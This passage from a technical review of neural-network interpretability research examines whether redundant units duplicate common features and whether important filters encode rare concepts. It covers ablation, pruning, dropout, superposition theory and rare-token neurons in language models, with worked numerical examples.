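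A feature may also have five copies, so removing two might do no damage. The third test is therefore to group filters with similar responses or weights, remove the whole group, and compare the damage with that from removing random groups from the same layer.

To check a suspected pair of copies further, the researcher can remove one filter and double the weights that connect the other to the next layer. In the example, the remaining filter would then add 6 and the network would work exactly as before. Amjad and colleagues point out in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) that one redundant neuron can always replace the other if the outgoing weights are adjusted, yet both will have high mutual information with the class. Kullback-Leibler selectivity has a similar problem, since the highest-ranked units might all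 detect the same class and leave the other classes without a detector. Selectivity scores for single units therefore cannot show whether the units duplicate one another.

### Removing pairs and groups

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) compared removing units one at a time and removing several at once. Their small network had 20 units in its first hidden layer and recognised 94.6 percent of MNIST digits. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, while removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, mainly through errors on the digit 1.

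They then looked for digits that the network still recognised after losing either of two units, but not after losing both. Removing units 12 and 19 together caused such errors on more than half of the 6s, although unit 19 had seemed to matter mostly for 1s. Units 4 and 16 were the pair whose joint removal did the most damage beyond the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For units 5 and 10, the new errors were concentrated among 1s and 3s that resembled one another, so these units may both have supported particular ways of writing those digits. Removing both also raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, more than the 3.59 points gained by the two single removals combined.

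Meyes and colleagues interpret the new errors as evidence that pairs of units represent the same features. But the errors could also arise if the units supplied different evidence for the same digit, as in the example of the wheels and windows. This explanation is at least as plausible, because a layer of 20 units has little room for copies.

A unit can be dispensable because other units do the same work or because it does almost none. The second explanation probably applies to four of the 20 units, which hardly mattered on their own. Their incoming weights had barely changed from their random initial values, which suggests that they had learned little.

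Meyes and colleagues also removed groups of filters from a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. They removed each filter together with the filters in its layer that had the most similar weights, up to a quarter of the layer. The damage was greatest in layers 33 and 46 (the numbering counts operations such as normalization as layers). In layer 40, removing 25 percent of the filters did barely more damage than removing 10 percent. The researchers suggest that other filters in that layer, or other layers, represent the same features.

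This is plausible, but they report no comparison with random groups of the same size, so it is unclear whether the similarity of the filters made any difference. If similar filters are copies, removing them together should do more damage than removing an equal number of dissimilar filters, because no copy remains to make up for the loss.

They then retrained the damaged networks. After losing a quarter of the filters in layer 33 or 46, the network recovered to within 1 point of its original top-5 accuracy in one epoch. Even after repeated removals had eliminated about 80 percent of the filters in one of these layers, retraining brought top-5 accuracy back to within 4 points. Ablation had done the most damage in these layers, so a filter can be easy to replace with more training even when the trained network has no ready substitute for it.

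### How many copies dropout encourages

Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout encourages a network to copy information across units, but only as many times as it needs to withstand the dropout rate used in training. If dropout switches off 10 percent of the units at each step, information held in one unit is missing 10 percent of the time. With two copies it is missing 1 percent of the time, and with three copies 0.1 percent, so a fourth copy would bring almost no benefit. But if a researcher later removes half of the units at random, there is a one in eight chance of losing all three copies.

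Their MNIST experiment tested this at dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. As expected, networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy quickly once the share of units removed exceeded the dropout rate. Networks trained on the true labels kept much more of their accuracy.

The networks trained on true labels were also about equally robust at all three dropout rates. If their robustness came from copies made in response to dropout, those trained with 30 percent dropout should have withstood more removals than those trained with 10 percent. The copying argument is therefore a better fit for networks that memorize than for networks that learn general patterns. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it does not directly show that the memorizing networks contained copies.

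### Removable units and redundant units

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A set of units is "prunable" if removing it barely changes the network's outputs. A unit is "redundant" if its activation is a weighted sum of the activations of other units in the same layer.

They prove that either property can occur without the other by constructing wider versions of a network that give exactly the same output. Suppose the original network has a unit with activation *u*, which the output layer multiplies by 2. The following pairs of units all produce 2*u*:

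| Units in the wider network | Output weights | Is one unit redundant? | Is one unit prunable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* and a copy of *u* | 2 and 0 | Yes | Yes |
| *u* and an unrelated unit *v* | 2 and 0 | No | Yes |
| *u* and a copy of *u* | 51 and −49 | Yes | No |

In the last row, the output is 51*u* − 49*u* = 2*u*. Removing the unit with weight 51 changes the output to −49*u*, and removing the other changes it to 51*u*. The network fails without either unit, even though they are perfect copies. A high correlation between two filters therefore doesn't guarantee that either is unimportant. The weight adjustment described above would still reveal the duplication, because one unit with an output weight of 2 could replace both.

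Casper and colleagues counted redundant units in real networks using principal component analysis, which finds the independent directions in which a layer's activations vary most. If 60 directions account for 95 percent of the variation in a layer of 100 units, 40 units count as redundant. They measured prunability by switching off random units until 20 percent of the network's answers changed. This second test treated every position in a feature map as a separate unit, so it does not show how many whole filters a network can lose.

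The networks ranged in width from a quarter of the usual to four times the usual, and included ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10. Each time the width doubled, the numbers of prunable and redundant units more than doubled on average, except for redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels.

Wider networks still gain units that are neither prunable nor redundant. Suppose doubling a layer from 100 to 200 units multiplies its redundant units by 2.5, from 20 to 50. The redundant share rises from 20 to 25 percent, but the number of other units also rises, from 80 to 150.

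Casper and colleagues found that changing the spread of AlexNet's random starting weights produced more prunable units and fewer redundant ones, or the reverse. Dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and altered copies of the training images had only modest effects. The number of redundant units also increased in networks trained on random labels, so high redundancy does not show that a network has learned general patterns. The researchers found no consistent link between a layer's depth and its share of prunable or redundant units.

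### Groups of neurons that carry the same information

A network can also hold several copies of a whole set of features even when no two of its neurons are alike. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied this in the last hidden layer. They kept a random group of neurons, set the layer's other neurons to zero, and tested the network without retraining it.

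Above a certain size, a random group could do nearly all the work of the layer:

| Task | Neurons in the layer | Smallest group that still classified almost all training images correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Telling odd from even digits (MNIST) | 512 | About 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | About 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | About 200 |

These layers therefore had room for about ten, five and five such groups, which Doimo and colleagues call "clones". One clone's activations were enough to reconstruct those of the full layer almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. Quadrupling the size of a group roughly halved its extra test error compared with the average of 20 wide networks, just as taking four times as many independent measurements halves the random error of their average. The copies were therefore useful because averaging over them reduced noise.

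Clones formed only in networks that were wide enough, trained with weight decay, and trained until they made no errors on their training images. None of the networks trained on ImageNet met the last condition. Even a ResNet50 with 8,192 neurons in its final layer, four times the usual number, misclassified about 8 percent of its training images and showed no sign of clones. Many of the selectivity experiments used ImageNet networks. In those experiments, copies of the whole representation are unlikely to explain why single ablations did so little damage, although copies of individual features still might.

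Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, did find redundancy in ImageNet networks, but they asked an easier question. They trained a new classifier for a different task on randomly chosen neurons from the layer before the output. With 20 percent of that layer's neurons in a ResNet50, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5 percent of the accuracy with all of them.

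The number of neurons the researchers could discard depended heavily on the task. With the same ResNet50, a classifier could lose 90 percent of the neurons and keep 90 percent of its full accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on breeds of pet. For the same accuracy threshold, it could lose only 50 percent on CIFAR-100 and 20 percent on 102 kinds of flower. So a neuron that is redundant for one task can be necessary for another. Redundancy nearly vanished when the researchers shrank the layer to eight neurons, but it hardly changed when they trained with dropout rates from 10 to 80 percent, which is further evidence that width affects redundancy more than dropout does.

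### What the copies have in common

If redundant filters duplicate common features, a random subset of neurons should preserve those features and lose the rarer ones. Two results from Nanda and colleagues fit this prediction. Classifiers based on large enough random subsets did about as well as those based on the same number of principal components, so the subsets seem to preserve the main ways in which images differ. When accuracy fell, it fell mostly in a few classes. But neither result shows how often the lost features occur in the data, and those classes may have been the hardest to classify.

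Another approach is to count how many filters serve each class. Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance*, describe a way to do this:

1. Cut a trained network after a chosen layer, and train a new output layer on that layer's feature maps.
2. Silence all the connections to the new output layer except those from one filter.
3. Run images of every class, and record the average signal that the filter sends to each class's output.
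4. Group the classes whose images produce strong signals for one another. These groups are the filter's "clusters".

In a VGG-11 trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the average filter had clusters covering about 11 classes in the fifth layer and fewer than five in the tenth. *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning* (2023) reports a simpler pattern for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Each of the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer had one cluster, usually of three classes, and all ten classes appeared about equally often, so about 150 filters favoured each class on average. There are only 120 ways to choose three classes out of ten, so many filters must have favoured the same three. *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* (Meir, Tzach and colleagues, 2023) reports that filters in networks trained on ImageNet also favour small clusters of classes.

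Filters that favour the same classes are not necessarily duplicates, since one may detect wheels and another windows. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so these counts cannot show whether common classes get more filters than rare ones.

Tzach and colleagues used the clusters to prune VGG-11, removing every connection between filters in neighbouring layers that had no class in common. This eliminated half of the connections in one layer and 90 percent in the last two convolutional layers. Accuracy fell only from 76 to 75.8 percent, and brief retraining restored it. Removing equally many connections at random reduced accuracy to chance level, 1 percent, and retraining raised it only to between 61 and 68 percent. The clusters therefore identify which connections matter, but the test removed no filters, so it does not show whether any filter could replace another. The researchers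 did remove whole units from the fully connected layers of a VGG-16. About 600 of the 4,096 units in one layer and 1,000 in the next favoured no class by their strict criterion, and removing them left accuracy unchanged. Like the four idle units in the MNIST network, these seem to have been dispensable because they contributed almost nothing.

The most direct recent evidence that heavily used features have more duplicates comes from language models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break down a layer's activations into a large set of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper ranked features by "dominance", their average share of the total activation, and counted two features as redundant if they added nearly the same direction to the model's activations. The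 most dominant quarter of features had a median of 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature, and had more than the average in 71.5 percent of the autoencoders.

This supports the hypothesis only in part. Dominance depends on how strongly a feature responds as well as how often, so a dominant feature is not necessarily a common one. The duplication may also come from the autoencoder's training rather than the language model's. Many of the redundant pairs were also active at different times. In one autoencoder, one feature responded to "the" and another mostly to possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. When Zhang and Wang added either feature's direction to the model's activations, the score of the same next word rose by a similar amount. But in most cases neither feature could make up for the loss of the other,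 because it was inactive when the other was active.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that after researchers pruned the weights of several language models, features that had rarely been active survived far better than frequent ones. This seems to contradict the hypothesis, because one might expect frequent features to survive better if they had more copies. However, pruning changes weights throughout the network and could damage all the copies of a feature at once.

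There is also evidence that filters with similar responses can have different functions. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found a cluster of filters in a VGG-16 that all responded to buttons or keys. They traced the network's score for a class backwards to calculate how much each filter had contributed to it:

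| Filter | Score for "remote control" | Score for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94, mainly round buttons | Raised it | Lowered it |
| 357, mainly keyboard keys | Lowered it | Raised it |
| 446, both shapes | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |

Filter 446 mattered instead for typewriter keyboards. Merging these filters because they respond to similar things would remove a distinction the network uses to tell the classes apart. The example relies on calculated contributions, not on ablations of the four filters, and it does not show how common such cases are. But it shows that correlated feature maps are not enough to establish that filters duplicate one another.

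No published study appears to have directly tested whether redundant filters in image networks duplicate common features. A test would need to measure how often each feature occurs in the training data, count the filters that represent it, and check whether those filters can replace one another. Researchers could add small symbols to the training images, with some symbols appearing in half of the images and others in one image in 200, and train the network to report which symbols are present. If the hypothesis is right, common symbols should have more filters that can replace one another, and removing a single filter should impair recognition of rare symbols more than common ones.

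## Testing whether important filters encode rare concepts

If common features have several copies and rare ones do not, the filters whose removal harms a network most might be those that encode rare concepts. Researchers have found neurons with an unusually strong effect on rare words, and have shown that removing many of a network's weights tends to change its answers on unusual images. But none of these studies compared whole filters for rare and common concepts, and the answer also depends on how one measures importance.

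### Why the answer depends on the measure

Overall accuracy can hide severe damage to a rare concept, just as it hides the damage to single classes that Zhou and colleagues found. Compare two filters:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that need the filter | 0.1% | 40% |
| Accuracy lost on those inputs without it | 50 points | 2 points |
| Overall accuracy lost | 0.05 points | 0.8 points |

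Filter B is 16 times as important as filter A when measured by overall accuracy, but filter A is 25 times as important when measured by the damage to the inputs that need each filter. Even if the network got every input that needs filter A wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points, so filter A could never match filter B on the first measure. Ranking filters by their effect on overall accuracy will therefore tend to favour common features.

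The mix of classes in the test set also affects how important a filter appears. Suppose a class makes up 0.1 percent of the training images but is one of ten classes with equal numbers of test images. A 50-point drop in accuracy on that class then lowers overall accuracy by 5 points. If the test set had the same class proportions as the training set, the same drop would lower overall accuracy by only 0.05 points.

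Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, found a similar distortion in language models. Researchers often test whether layers specialise in one kind of task by ablating early or late layers and comparing the damage on two collections of text. Li and colleagues showed that layers can look specialised simply because solutions to maths problems contain far more numbers and blank space than encyclopedia articles do. They recommend repeating the comparison with the same mix of target tokens in both collections. A study of rare concepts should likewise record how often each concept occurs in the training and test data, and measure the damage on the inputs that contain it.

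### How a network divides limited space among features

A layer with fewer units than features cannot give every feature a unit of its own. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how training should divide the space. They represent each feature *i* by an arrow, *w*ᵢ, whose coordinates give the strength with which the feature drives each unit. The feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

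capacity of feature *i* = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

The product *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ is zero when two arrows are at right angles, and its size grows as they line up. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and two features that share one dimension equally each have a capacity of 1/2. Three arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, have products of −1/2 with one another, so each has a capacity of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. These capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in a plane. The total capacity in a layer cannot exceed its number of dimensions.

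The loss is lowest when each additional bit of capacity goes to the feature where it helps most. The network should ignore a feature if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss more elsewhere. It should give a feature a full dimension if even the last bit reduces the loss more there than it would anywhere else. All other features share dimensions, each with enough capacity that an additional bit would help them all equally.

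Scherlis and colleagues applied this reasoning to a toy network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ². Here *x*ᵢ is the strength of a feature in the input and *v*ᵢ is its value, or how much it counts towards the answer. Features that share dimensions interfere only when they are active at the same time. Sharing therefore causes little interference when features are sparse, meaning each is inactive for most inputs.

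Suppose there are *N* features and *D* dimensions, and one feature is *V* times as valuable as each of the others. If the features are very sparse, capacity is proportional to value until the favoured feature has a full dimension. It gets one when

*V* ≥ (*N* − 1) ÷ (*D* − 1)

With 10 features and 4 dimensions, the threshold is 9 ÷ 3 = 3. Once the favoured feature has a dimension to itself, the other nine share the remaining three, so each has a third of a dimension. A feature three times as valuable gets three times as much, which is one dimension. When *V* is 1, all ten features have a capacity of 0.4. When *V* is 2, the favoured feature has 0.73 and the others have 0.36 each.

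The thresholds change when features are active more often. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same 10 features and 4 dimensions, assuming an active feature is equally likely to have any strength within a fixed range.

| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Network ignores the favoured feature if *V* is below | Feature gets a full dimension if *V* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
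| 20% | 0.43 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 2.93 |
| Close to 0% | 0 | 3 |

In the first row, features never share. The network fully represents the most valuable ones and leaves out the rest. As features become sparser, it leaves out fewer of them, and more of them share.

This model doesn't compare rare features with common ones. It assumes that all features are independent and equally sparse, so each row of the table makes *every* feature rarer. It also gives all features the same variance, which means that a feature active on 1 percent of inputs has to be about ten times as strong when it appears as one that is always active. Without this scaling, a feature that appears a third as often, but just as strongly, has a third of the variance and so roughly a third of the value. Each appearance would have to matter three times as much to make up the difference. The theory therefore suggests that a network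 will ignore most rare features or make them share space with other features, unless mistakes about them increase the loss unusually sharply.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied features of unequal frequency in a toy network that compresses many features into a few dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Changing the penalty on large weights produced two kinds of behavior, and the network represented frequent features better in both. In "weak superposition", it kept only the most frequent features. In "strong superposition", it represented all of them, but the most frequent ones were nearly at right angles to one another and the rarer ones overlapped more.

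Four families of language models appear to be in the strong regime. The overlaps between their token vectors are roughly inversely proportional to the model's width, as the toy network predicts, and so is the part of the loss that depends on model size. The loss result is weaker evidence than the overlaps, because an earlier theory, in which wider networks average out noise, predicts the same relationship.

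Frequency may also affect how a network stores a feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a network that compressed information about words into 800 dimensions. The 522 most frequent words were in "linear superposition", where related words overlap in a useful way. The network needed a nonlinear step to filter out interference for 4,073 other words.

These theories don't predict which *filter* will hold a feature. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that rotating a set of features can mix them across neurons while leaving the features at right angles to one another. A feature can therefore have a full dimension to itself but be spread across several filters. The theories suggest that common features will have less interference, but to predict the effect of removing a filter, we also need to know how the features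 line up with the filters.

### Neurons with a strong effect on rare tokens

The most direct search for units that matter to rare items comes from research on language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, studied two families of fairly small models, GPT-2 and Pythia. They looked at the last feed-forward layer, which is the last layer of ordinary neurons before the prediction. From 25,088 tokens of web text, they kept the correctly spelled English words that were in the rarer half by frequency in the training data. They then fixed one neuron at a time at its mean activation and recorded the change in loss on each rare token. They defined a neuron's influence as the average size of this change, whether the loss rose or fell.

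They ranked the neurons by influence and found three groups. In the middle group, about 11 percent of the neurons, influence fell steadily with rank, following a power law. The top 1.7 percent, which they call the plateau, had more influence than this power law would predict. The remaining 87.4 percent had almost no influence. The plateau was missing early in training and developed gradually.

The plateau included neurons that made rare tokens more likely and others that made them less likely. Since the measure ignores the direction of the change, a neuron could rank near the top because removing it improved the prediction of rare tokens.

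The same researchers used a stricter definition of "rare" in *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025). They discarded extremely rare tokens, which had given erratic results, then counted the remaining tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency as rare and those above it as common. The plateau now held about 1 percent of the neurons. When they repeated the ranking for common tokens, they found a smooth decline with no plateau. The result held in several sizes of both model families, and they report that other cut-offs gave a similar pattern.

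The two cut-offs differ more in how much text they cover than their percentiles suggest. If a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of language, the rarer half of a 50,000-token vocabulary makes up about 6 percent of text, and the rarest 15 percent makes up only 1.4 percent. A sample of 25,088 tokens would then contain about 1,500 tokens from the first group and 360 from the second, before any further filtering. If the percentiles refer to the vocabulary and the filtering came after the sampling, the second study measured influence on rare tokens from at most a few hundred examples, which makes the exact ranking of neurons less certain.

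A third study, *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025), found a plateau of only 15 to 20 neurons for rare tokens and again none for common ones. Its main text divides rare from common tokens at the 50th percentile, but its appendix defines rare tokens as those occurring fewer than 100 times in the training text and common ones as those occurring more than 10,000 times. These definitions produce very different sets of tokens, so it is unclear how rare the tokens in the main result were.

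### Do these neurons form a group?

The later papers tested whether the plateau neurons form separate modules or are "distributed" among the others. Neurons in this kind of layer have no meaningful positions, so a module is a set of neurons whose activations are closely related. The researchers linked neurons with related activations and calculated modularity, which is high when a network of links splits into tightly connected groups. They compared the plateau neurons with random neurons.

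| Model | Plateau neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Modularity was 1.5 to 2.5 times as high for the plateau neurons in all five models, but the difference was statistically significant only in the largest Pythia model. Liu, Wang and Li conclude that the neurons are distributed rather than clustered, but the figures do not support that conclusion well. If there were no real difference and the models were independent, the plateau neurons would score higher in all five only one time in 32. Models from the same family are not fully independent, but the consistent direction is at least weak evidence for clustering.

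Liu linked neurons by the correlation between their activations and found a clearer negative result. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, modularity was 0.03 to 0.05 for plateau neurons and 0.04 for random ones. In the largest GPT-2 model, it was 0.07 to 0.11 for plateau neurons and 0.09 for random ones. Correlation misses some relationships that the earlier study's measure can detect, and such relationships among the plateau neurons may explain why the results differ.

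There was more consistent evidence that rare tokens have no special route to these neurons. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and their patterns for rare and common tokens had a correlation of 0.89. Removing the head with the most effect on the plateau neurons changed their activations about as much as removing a random head did. Removing all the heads in a layer lowered their activations by 42 to 50 percent.

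The evidence that the neurons act together is mixed. *Distributed Specialization* found that, in every model, the activations of plateau neurons varied in fewer independent directions than those of random neurons. But in the first study, the average correlation between neurons that favour rare tokens was only 0.004 to 0.036, so any coordination between pairs of them must be slight. In one GPT-2 model, the average was 0.004 for these neurons and 0.012 for random ones.

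### Responding to rare tokens and affecting them

A neuron can have a large effect on rare tokens without being selective for them. All three studies chose neurons by their effect on the loss, not by when they were active. *No Clustering, No Routing* describes the plateau neurons as "largely inactive" for common tokens, but it reports no comparison of their activations for rare and common tokens. The lack of a plateau for common tokens shows only that no group of neurons stands out in its influence on those tokens. The rare-token plateau neurons could still be active on common tokens and have moderate effects.

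Suppose a neuron is always active and lowers the score of every rare token by 1, and that rare tokens have a total probability of 10 percent while it is in place. Removing the neuron multiplies the odds of a rare token by *e*, or about 2.72, which raises their total probability to 23 percent. The loss then falls by 0.84 if the correct token is rare and rises by 0.16 if it is common. The neuron therefore affects the loss more than five times as much on rare tokens, although its activation is the same in every case and it encodes nothing about any particular rare word, only about frequency in general.

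Some neurons seem to work somewhat like this. According to *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), Stolfo and colleagues identified "token frequency neurons" in 2024 that affect a model's confidence more than its direct predictions. Liu, Wang and Li based their ablation method on that work. Some of their plateau neurons could be token frequency neurons, particularly those that make rare tokens less likely.

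To test whether a plateau neuron encodes a rare word or adjusts for word frequency, one could compare its activation just before rare and common tokens, then measure its effect on both. A neuron that encodes a rare word should be active mainly where that word is likely and should affect few other words, whereas one that adjusts for frequency should affect thousands of rare words at once. The comparison should also use rare and common tokens with similar initial loss, because a rare token usually starts with a lower probability and its loss has more room to change.

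*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) comes closer to such a test by working in the opposite order, starting with features tied to a single token and removing them. In all eight combinations of model and autoencoder, removing such a feature lowered the score of its token more than removing matched features did. This links a narrow response to a specific effect. However, the result is for autoencoder features, not neurons, and it does not show that the effect is larger for rare tokens.

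The rare-token studies provide fairly good evidence that a few neurons have an outsized influence on predicting rare tokens. They do not show that these neurons encode rare concepts, and they tested only the final feed-forward layer.

### What pruned image networks get wrong

For images, most of the evidence comes from pruning. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. Removing 90 percent of the weights lowered a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7 to 72.6 percent. In 637 of the 1,000 classes, the change in accuracy differed significantly from this overall change. Chance alone would produce about 50 such classes, so it explains little of this result, but it could explain most of the 68 classes found at 30 percent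 pruning.

The researchers then looked for images where the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from the unpruned networks'. At 90 percent pruning, this was true of about 10 percent of the test images. Eighty-five volunteers examined 1,230 images without knowing which were in this group.

| Property of the image | Answer changed | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20% | 9% |
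| Several objects | 59% | 40% |
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 44% | 9% |
| Abstract version of the object, such as a drawing | 6% | 3% |
| Blur, overlaid text or similar flaws | 14% | 14% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning harms performance on the "long tail" of less frequent cases. Drawings of an object may well be rare in the training data, but pictures with several objects are not, and a fine distinction can be hard even with many examples. The selection method also favours difficult images, since a small change in the network is most likely to alter the answer when two answers were already close. The unpruned networks were right on only 40 percent of the images whose answers changed, compared with 77 percent of all images. The study shows that pruning affects difficult and ambiguous images most, but it doesn't show how much of their difficulty comes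 from rarity.

An experiment could separate rarity from difficulty by changing which class is rare. One set of networks would be trained on few pictures of foxes and many of owls, and another set on the reverse. If pruning harmed accuracy on whichever class was rare, the inherent difficulty of recognizing foxes or owls could not explain it.

A later study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), did measure frequency. It used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and trained a ResNet-18 to tell whether a person had blond hair. Blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training images and blond women 14 percent. The data set labels people only as male or not male. Pruning 95 percent of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7 to 93.4 percent.

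The researchers emphasise that the rate at which networks wrongly classified people as blond rose by 50 percent for men and only 6 percent for women. They link this to the small number of blond men in the data. But such errors occur on pictures of men who are *not* blond, a much larger group. The errors on blond men themselves give a different picture:

| Group | Error | Error rate before pruning | Error rate after pruning |
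|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | Classified as not blond | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women | Classified as not blond | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Other men | Classified as blond | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Other women | Classified as blond | 4.12% | 4.38% |

Pruning raised the error rate by 5.3 percentage points for blond men, the rare group, and by 7.7 points for blond women, the common group. But the unpruned networks had recognised only 37 percent of blond men, so the smaller rise removed 14 percent of the correct answers for that group, compared with about 10 percent for blond women. Which group pruning harmed more therefore depends on whether harm is measured in percentage points or as the share of correct answers lost.

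The effect also depends on how heavily and how carefully one prunes. *Bias in pruned vision models* (2023) reports that some networks with less than 10 percent of their weights left were no less accurate than unpruned ones and not much more biased. Removing still more weights increased bias. The researchers trained the networks for a relatively long time, because this improved accuracy and reduced bias. Some of the damage in other studies may therefore come from the training schedule rather than the loss of weights that rare cases need.

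A more basic problem with using these studies as evidence that important filters encode rare concepts is that pruning removed the smallest weights, which the method treats as the least important. If rare cases suffered most, this suggests that they depended on weights that seemed dispensable. That fits the arithmetic at the start of this section, in which a filter can be vital to a few inputs and look unimportant on average. The studies also removed individual weights, so they cannot show whether any whole filter encoded a rare concept.

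### Channels that hold memorized examples

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 after giving a random 10 percent of the images wrong labels, which the network could learn only by memorizing them. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they removed whole channels by setting them to zero, one after another, until the network changed its answer. At each step they chose the channel that seemed to matter most to that image and least to a random batch of others.

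Changing the network's answer required removing an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For more than 90 percent of the memorized images, removing fewer than 10 channels was enough. Accuracy on other training images was about 10 percent higher after the removals for a mislabelled image than after those for a correctly labelled one. The channels were spread over several layers.

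Maini and colleagues conclude that a small number of channels hold each memorized example. This is plausible, but the number of channels that must be removed to change the network's answer also depends on how far that answer's score leads the next one. If each removal lowers the score by 1, an image with a lead of 5 changes after about five removals and one with a lead of 15 after about 15, even if both use equally many channels. A mislabelled image probably has a smaller lead, because its label conflicts with the rest of the training data. The lower damage to other images is better evidence of specialised channels, although removing fewer channels would also tend to do less damage.

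In a second experiment, the researchers forced this kind of specialisation. They kept some channels active for all images and assigned each training image a small set of additional channels, which were active only for the images assigned to them. After training, they switched off all the additional channels:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images | 99.3% | 3.1% |
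| Correctly labelled training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| New images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

Most of the images that the network had classified correctly before and now got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the dataset. Training can therefore concentrate unusual cases in chosen channels. But removing those channels raised accuracy on new images, so they slightly harmed the network's general performance even though they were important for some training images.

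A wrong label is also a poor substitute for a rare concept. A network that has seen ten pictures of a rare bird can learn something that helps it recognise an eleventh, whereas memorising that one frog is labelled "truck" helps with nothing else. Maini and colleagues also studied unusual images with their original labels, but they examined only whole layers and did not repeat the channel-by-channel search. They found that no single layer was responsible for these images. This work provides fairly good evidence that individual examples can depend on a few channels, but little evidence about rare concepts that generalise.

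### Concepts that remain after pruning

Pruning may change which concepts a network relies on even when its accuracy stays the same. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* with a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from before training, and retrained the network. Accuracy was 84.2 percent before pruning and 84.0 percent with 70 percent of the weights removed.

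They then looked for concepts using a method called CRAFT. It cuts images of a class into smaller pieces, finds patterns that recur in the network's activations, and estimates how much each pattern affects the network's answer. For the class "parachute", the most influential concept in the unpruned network was brightly coloured canopies against a blue sky. With 10 or 20 percent of the weights removed, the main concepts were still clear, but the surroundings varied less. From 30 percent onward, parachute parts increasingly appeared alongside unrelated textures and water scenes. At 70 percent, the top concept still included parachutes, but most of the others were mixed or irrelevant.

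The study ranked concepts by their influence on the answer and did not count how often they occurred in the training images, so it cannot show that pruning preserves common concepts and destroys rare ones. The researchers also judged the concepts by eye, and for only one class. They retrained the network after each round of pruning, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between training runs, which they could have estimated by retraining the unpruned network several times. Suwal and colleagues also cite earlier work by Frankle and Bau, who used Network Dissection and found that a heavily pruned ResNet-50 kept most of its human-recognisable concepts. The parachute example is a reason to check what a pruned network has learned even when its accuracy is unchanged, but it is not evidence that the network's important filters encode rare concepts.

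## Raising or lowering selectivity during training

Researchers can test whether a network needed to learn its selective units by penalising or rewarding selectivity during training. Ablation can't show this because it removes units after training, whereas a network trained with a penalty can find another solution as it learns. Redundancy is also less of a problem than in ablation, because the penalty applies to every copy of a selective unit.

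Leavitt and Morcos introduced this method in 2020. They found that image classifiers could do without much of their class selectivity, and that increasing it reduced accuracy. A later study found that strongly suppressing selectivity does lasting harm if the suppression starts at the very beginning of training and continues.

### Adding selectivity to the loss

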